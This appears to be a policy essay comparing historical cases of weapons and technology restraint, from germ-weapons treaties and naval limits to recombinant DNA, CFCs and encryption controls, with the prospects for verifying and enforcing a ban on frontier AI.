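President Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons in November 1969. The United States gave up little by doing so. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable in battle, and the country already had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Germ weapons were also cheap, so international acceptance of them would mostly have helped weaker countries.

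The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or keeping germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but allows any quantity that has a peaceful justification, such as vaccine research. Many countries with a competent pharmaceutical industry could make such weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

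The Soviet Union signed the convention and expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines and also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. According to Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, Biopreparat eventually employed about 30,000 people at dozens of sites, and the wider Soviet programme employed about twice as many. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans could not easily have proved otherwise.

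In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several prominent Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and was the first senior insider to reveal the scale of the programme. American and British experts visited some of the sites in 1991, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation the next year. Researchers later showed that the victims had mostly lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

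Biopreparat is bad news for anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. If its staff averaged 15,000 over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, he was one person in

15,000 × 16 = 240,000 person-years.

At that rate, a project with 300 people would have about a 0.1% chance of exposure each year. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it, the figure would be 95%. The Soviet Union was an extreme case, because it closed its borders and many employees knew only their own part of the work. But states like it are the most likely to attempt a large secret project. Pasechnik could defect only because his superiors let him travel to France.

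Negotiators spent the 1990s drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. The convention still has no way to check compliance.

### Chemical weapons and a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. Any country with a modern chemical industry could produce these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction and inspects commercial plants that handle certain chemicals. Almost every country has joined the convention. Egypt and North Korea are among the few that have not, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

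Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of them Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stock in July 2023, more than ten years after the final deadline. The work ran late mainly because it was expensive and difficult to burn or neutralise the agents safely near people's homes.

The convention also lets a member demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. That makes an inspection much harder to block than under MIRI's draft AI agreement. But no government demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Some feared retaliatory requests, and others did not want to reveal how they had learned of a suspicious site.

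In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept some. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have had links to the country's chemical weapons programme, many more than Syria had declared.

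Russia itself may have cheated. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. No inspection system could reliably find the few grams needed for a murder, but the tonnes an army needs are much harder to make and store in secret.

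Great powers could give up chemical weapons without losing much military strength. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead, and masks and suits can protect a well-equipped army. Gas is more useful against people without such equipment, which helps explain why the Syrian government valued it more than the United States did.

### Battleships between the wars

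Battleships were the main measure of naval strength in 1921, and the United States, Britain and Japan were building new ones at enormous cost. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, these three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many they already had. The treaty set the ratio of their total battleship tonnages at 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, respectively. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

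Japan's navy had wanted a limit of 70% of American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew Japan would accept 60%. In return for the lower limit, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments reported their ships to one another, and naval attachés watched the shipyards, since a battleship takes years to build and is nearly impossible to hide.

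A warship's size is easier to conceal than its existence. Italy built heavy cruisers that exceeded the Washington Naval Treaty's 10,000-ton limit by more than 10%. The British found this out in 1936, when one of them, the *Gorizia*, docked at Gibraltar for repairs. Japan also built cruisers over the limit.

The treaty also shifted competition to other kinds of ships. Navies built more cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, until a 1930 agreement closed most of that gap. The treaty also let countries convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, including the *Akagi*, the flagship of the Japanese carrier force that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

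Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it was free of the treaty's limits at the end of 1936. The following year it began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, at about 65,000 tons. The treaty had held for almost 15 years. It is the best evidence that leading powers can restrain a weapon they consider decisive, but they only capped their battleships, and each kept a fleet that could defend its own waters. When Japan decided that the ratio between the fleets no longer suited it, the other powers had no way to keep it in the treaty.

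### Weapons that nobody built

States have also given up weapons without any treaty. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though many still need study. In the 1950s the physicist Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It never got beyond plans. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", radioactive material meant to be spread over a city or battlefield.

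In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas warns that people tend to forget such cases. The hydrogen bomb is well known, but a weapon that nobody built is recorded only in archives and footnotes. When historians rediscover one, people often assume that it could never have worked and that states would have raced to build it if it could. Forgetting these cases and dismissing them both make restraint look rarer than it was.

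But some weapons really were of little use, as Maas acknowledges. Teller's bomb illustrates the point. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power, so the area destroyed grows with the power raised to two-thirds. The largest bomb anyone has tested, a Soviet one in 1961, had a power of 50 megatons. Teller's would have been 200 times as powerful, but would have destroyed only

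200^(2/3) ≈ 34

times the area. Two hundred separate bombs could have destroyed 200 times the area, and a general could have aimed each at a different target. Death dust had similar drawbacks. It loses its strength in storage as the radioactivity decays, it acts slowly, and an ordinary nuclear weapon does far more damage. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against radiological weapons in 1979, but other states never adopted it, and armies still didn't build them in quantity.

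Weather control is another doubtful case. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft seeded clouds to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Maas credits treaties with ending the programme, but it stopped in 1972, after press reports exposed it, and the treaty banning such methods did not open for signature until 1977. The military value of the cloud seeding was also unclear, because nobody could tell how much of the rain would have fallen anyway.

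An invented example shows how forgetting abandoned weapons and counting useless ones can offset each other. Suppose states consider 100 dangerous weapons, build 60 useful ones and drop 40, of which 30 were useless. The true rate of restraint is 40%. If people remember 90% of the weapons that states built but only 20% of those they dropped, they will recall 54 and 8 and think the rate is 13%, which is the bias Maas describes. But states dropped only 10 of the 70 useful weapons, or 14%, so the pessimist's impression would be almost right for useful weapons, though for the wrong reason. Nobody knows the real proportions, so a long list of abandoned weapons is not enough to conclude that states would probably give up a valuable one.

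Japan between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries is a better example of restraint over something useful. Maas cites the firearms ban of the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, and says it lasted 250 years. "Ban" is too strong, since the government licensed gunsmiths and farmers kept guns to scare animals. Still, Japan had once used firearms on a huge scale, and it largely stopped improving them. It could do this because one government controlled the whole country and no foreign power threatened it. American warships ended that security in 1853, and Japan rearmed quickly.

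### How secret cheating came to light

| Violation | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's overweight cruisers | About 5 years | Repairs in a British dock |
| Soviet germ weapons | About 14 years after the ban took effect | A defector |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | 3 or 4 years | American satellites |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | About 10 years | Defeat in war and the inspections that followed |
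| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 1 to 3 years | Samples taken by inspectors |
| Syria's undeclared sarin | About 3 years | An attack that used it |

The table can include only cheating that somebody discovered, so it probably makes detection look better than it is. Even among these cases, planned monitoring caught only the radar and the plutonium. A radar the size of an office block is easy to see from space, and plutonium leaves chemical traces that reveal when someone separated it. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout the 1980s while the secret work went on elsewhere, sometimes in nearby buildings. The agency later asked members to accept wider inspections, including visits to undeclared sites, and most have agreed.

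Finding a violation did not always end it. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993. The next year North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors, but the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors caught it. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, so nobody was willing to do enough to stop North Korea. The inspections and the deal probably delayed the bomb by years.

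Some undetected cheating is tolerable if a small violation gives the cheater little advantage. Biopreparat ran for years without giving the Soviet Union any known advantage over the West, and a hidden canister of nerve agent cannot win a war. Baruch made a similar assumption about atomic weapons in 1946, saying that presumably "no nation would think of starting a war with only one bomb". A ban on superintelligence would leave no room for undetected cheating if a single machine were enough to overpower everyone else.

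## Civilian technologies that were held back, and how AI compares

A government that gives up a weapon loses some military strength. Stopping a civilian technology also deprives customers of products and companies of income. AI is mainly a commercial technology, so the closest tests of whether people could stop it are cases where somebody gave up money or knowledge by holding back. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that people will inevitably build AI that replaces workers, so it might as well join in. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still choose which technologies to develop.

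### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

The best-known story of a country giving up a useful technology comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought muskets there in 1543, local smiths copied them, and by 1575 armies were winning battles with them in Japan's civil wars. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese went back to the sword for more than 200 years. A 1979 Kirkus review called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

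Historians of Japan reject most of Perrin's account. Peter Lorge calls it "simply wrong", as quoted by lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. Enomoto (2018) uses Japanese research in *Giving Up the Gun?* to show that villagers often had more guns than the warriors who ruled them. In 1687, villagers in the territory of Matsumoto owned over 1,000 firearms, while its warriors owned only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back the next year.

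People did change how they used guns. In 1610 the shogunate, the military government of the Tokugawa family, threatened to wipe out any village that fought over land or water with bows, spears or firearms. Villagers brought guns to later uprisings but mostly fired them as signals, and their lords rarely shot at the villagers. Villagers also needed weapons less, because the lords now protected them from bandits and hostile neighbours.

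Perrin's claims about the development of guns are better supported. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), confirms that the shogunate tightly restricted gun manufacture, though gunsmiths continued to supply the government. Recorded production fell sharply, and lupusyonderboy calculates that 32 years of production at the rate for most of the eighteenth century could not have armed the 10,000 gunners at one battle in 1575. Perrin writes that Dutch traders once offered the shogun flintlock pistols, which fire without a burning cord, but the shogun was not interested.

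Isolation did not completely cut Japan off from new designs, because the Dutch kept trading at Nagasaki. Peace probably mattered more, since no lord had to match a neighbour's better guns once the civil wars ended. Japan never reversed the spread of firearms, but it came close to what MIRI's draft agreement proposes for AI, which is to keep using what exists and stop improving it. No government deciding about AI today is as free of serious rivals as the shogunate was.

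### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms; the result is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

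In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have ignored it. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the moratorium with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits.

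The moratorium had lasted about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, made similar safeguards a condition of its grants in 1976. As experiments did not show the feared dangers, it relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed no special approval.

The safeguards made work much harder for some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory to find strict enough containment. Genentech, then a young company, assembled the gene from chemicals instead, which was subject to looser rules, and became the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

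Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work voluntarily, at least for a few months. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Researchers could also investigate the danger safely by starting with weakened bacteria. AI developers could copy the system of graded safeguards, but the episode provides little evidence about whether competing companies could stop for decades.

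### Human cloning and edited babies

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. According to Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*, WIRED magazine regularly presented human cloning as the future for the next five years. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in the magazine that "Fear of clones is just another form of racism."

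Dozens of countries have outlawed cloning to produce a baby. The United States has no federal law against it, and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect claimed a birth in 2002 but never let anyone test the child.

Human cloning is probably within reach, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, but few people have much reason to use it. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 cloned eggs, and parents would face a high risk of miscarriage or a sick child. Most infertile couples can use ordinary fertility treatment or a donor. The ban on cloning has deprived few people of something they wanted, so it is weak evidence about whether a ban would work on a technology that companies badly want.

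Editing an embryo's genes is more tempting, because it might prevent inherited disease in the child and its descendants. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter human cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to risks for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally.

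Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans or the pregnancy and had not reported him to the authorities, which is a reason to doubt that colleagues would expose a secret AI project. The punishment did seem to deter others. By the end of 2025 no other scientist had publicly claimed to have produced a gene-edited baby, and China had made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. He left prison in 2022 and returned to gene-editing research.

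Commercial interest in embryo editing is growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether the technique could be safe. Since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryo editing, but the ban lapses unless Congress renews it each year.

### Nuclear power without a ban

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would generate 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have generated about 20% since the late 1980s. Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied the case for AI Impacts, gives both figures in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. No federal law banned new plants, but between 1978 and 2013 no American utility started building a reactor that it later finished.

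Regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes when a plant was half built, and each delay meant more interest on the loans. Fewer plants also meant less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. The cost of a new technology often falls by a roughly constant fraction every time total production doubles. If that fraction is 20%, for illustration, five doublings bring the cost down to

0.8^5 ≈ 33%

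of where it started, while an industry that stops after two doublings is left at 64%. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, nuclear costs fell in this way until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition interrupted the process.

AI Impacts blames safety regulation for a tenfold increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants. This may overstate regulation's role in stopping the industry, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates made large projects expensive. Utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

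The slowdown also varied by country. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, while neighbouring France came to rely on it for most of its electricity, and China has built more reactors this century than any other country. Heninger nevertheless argues that American regulation held back nuclear power worldwide. He cites an experimental Chinese molten-salt reactor, a supposedly new type based on a design that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran in the 1960s. He thinks that when regulation destroys a centre of innovation, it does not usually reappear in another country.

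That would be encouraging for a country considering a national ban on AI, except that China already has AI companies only months behind the American ones, so the expertise would not need to move there. Restraint can also weaken when a rich customer wants the technology. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner would first restart, to match the power that Microsoft's data centres use.

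### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Several scientists saw making one as a long-term goal until they studied what it might do.

In December 2024 they and others published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report, as described in The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They argued that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack a mirror bacterium. Immune systems might not recognise it, and most antibiotics would probably not work on it. It could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Nobody can fully confirm these predictions without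 making the organism, which the scientists thought would take at least ten years and a large investment.

In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone agrees that mirror life should not exist. Governments and international bodies have begun to act on that agreement. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high", and UNESCO's bioethics committee has asked for a global moratorium.

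The US government announced on 28 July that it would no longer fund certain dangerous biological research, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy itself, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), places the creation of mirror organisms in the forbidden category. But CITI Program, which trains researchers to follow such rules, points out that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work, and that such a ban would take a new law. No binding international ban exists either.

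Mirror life resembles superintelligence in that a single escaped creation might cause a global catastrophe. Mirror life is much easier to give up, because nobody expects to profit from a mirror bacterium. Individual mirror molecules are useful, though. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, which helps them last longer in the body. Scientists therefore disagree about how early on the path to a mirror bacterium research should stop. AI developers have the same difficulty, since a model that helps to design medicines may also be a step towards superintelligence, and such models earn far more money than mirror molecules do.

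### Encryption and alcohol

Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export it only if the secret key was at most 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Americans could buy a 128-bit version, which had about 3 × 10^26 times as many. In 1995 a French researcher with around 120 computers found a 40-bit key in eight days.

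The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed PGP's code in a book, which anyone could legally export and scan into a computer. A 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

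The encryption rules did have some effect, since much ordinary software continued to use weak encryption for years. But any foreign government or criminal who wanted strong encryption could get it. Algorithms and model weights are as easy to copy as PGP was, though chips are not. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

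American Prohibition, which banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920, failed for different reasons. Millions of people wanted to drink, anyone could ferment fruit at home, and smugglers could bring alcohol in along thousands of miles of border and coast. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level and then rose to 60–70%. During the Depression the government also wanted the tax revenue, and the states ratified repeal in December 1933.

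A law that took away people's existing chatbots might meet similar resistance, particularly because people can already download models and run them at home. A ban on superintelligence alone would not take away anything people already use, and nobody can build a superintelligence at home.

### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts has looked for "resisted technological temptations", cases in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. According to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers gathered possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed investigations.

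| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups opposed even experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards and medical custom |

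Cooling the planet through geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year, and the estimated benefit is roughly a thousand times that, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). Large countries say they hold back because nobody knows whether it is safe, but opponents block the experiments that might show whether it is.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially if regulators can enforce them. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would risk its reputation and perhaps its existence. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because the public blames officials who approve something harmful but seldom notices when they reject something good. Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small. Research on cooling the planet was almost taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal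 raised it publicly in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

Investors have sometimes avoided a technology even though no norm or real law stood against it. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog says English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Modern AI companies have lawyers who would check whether a ban existed. But investors might still hesitate to fund a huge data centre if they thought a ban was likely to come before it made a profit.

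The main weakness of AI Impacts' three cases, as its own staff point out, is that the benefits to society were enormous but it is unclear how much any single decision-maker could have kept. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps people whether or not they pay the utility. A vaccine maker that finished a month earlier might not have sold many more doses. AI Impacts cannot tell whether the real incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and it expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than nuclear utilities could. I think this makes the cases much better evidence that societies will forgo benefits than that companies will forgo profits.

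CFCs are a case of restraint by companies that had profits to lose. AI Impacts lists the case but has not investigated it. The chemicals were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and they damaged the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production, and they later agreed to end it. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, came to support this as it developed replacements it could sell. Monitoring stations later detected illegal production in eastern China from traces in the air, and emissions fell after the discovery became public.

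### Conditions that make restraint easier

The next table rates eight cases, including some weapons that states limited by treaty, on six conditions that plausibly help restraint last. "Yes" always means the condition favours restraint, so "Yes" under "low value" means people had little to lose. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Few capable actors | Visible activity | Clear line | Low value | Stigma | Substitute | Result |
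|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Limits held for almost 15 years |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Nine nuclear states, fewer than many feared |
| Germ weapons | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No credible case |
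| US nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Growth stalled for decades |
| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Almost eliminated |
| Encryption exports | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Government gave up |
| Alcohol in the US | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Repealed |
| **Frontier AI in 2026** | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Not yet known |

AI rates best on its chip supply, which makes it easier to control than biology. He Jiankui needed only a small team and the cooperation of fertility doctors to create gene-edited babies, and a germ-weapons laboratory can grow its stock from a few cells. Chips have to be manufactured, and very few suppliers make them, though algorithmic progress may weaken this advantage.

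Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing, so AI activity is only partly visible. AI Impacts contrasts this with a nuclear plant, which inspectors can recognise early in construction. The line between permitted and forbidden AI is even less clear, as the problems with the Sanders–Casar bill's definitions show.

Of these factors, value makes AI hardest to hold back. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal and sell the same electricity, and DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs. A company that gave up superintelligence could still sell today's models and specialised systems, so the entry under "Substitute" is "Partly". But its investors may have paid for the chance to automate most human work, which those products would not give them. Governments also see military uses for AI. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast,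 but building more capable models is still prestigious and well paid. A halt would require that work to carry a stigma closer to that of human cloning.

Restraint on AI may also need to be more complete to succeed. A few illegal CFC plants did limited damage to the ozone layer, and He Jiankui's violation affected three children. AI Impacts warns that if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as effective as the slowdown in nuclear power would not be enough.

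The table can't be turned into reliable odds, because the scores depend on how the conditions are weighted. If each "Yes" counts as 1 and each "Partly" as ½, frontier AI scores 2½ out of 6, above alcohol (1½) and encryption (1) and just below germ weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons (both 3). But if the first two columns count double, because a halt is hard to enforce when there are many actors or their activity is hidden, AI rises to 4 and overtakes germ weapons, which stay at 3. The table doesn't show which weighting is right, and eight cases are far too few to test the 729 (3^6) possible combinations of three ratings on six conditions.

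The choice of cases is a worse problem. The table includes encryption and alcohol because restraint failed, and human cloning because it held, so the proportion of successes depends on who chose the cases. Anyone who rates a case also knows how it ended, and may judge that CFCs were easier to define because the ban worked. Maas's collection of about 160 possible cases can't be used to estimate the odds either, because he was looking for restraint. For that, researchers would need a list of technologies that people seriously tried to stop, chosen without regard to whether the attempts succeeded.
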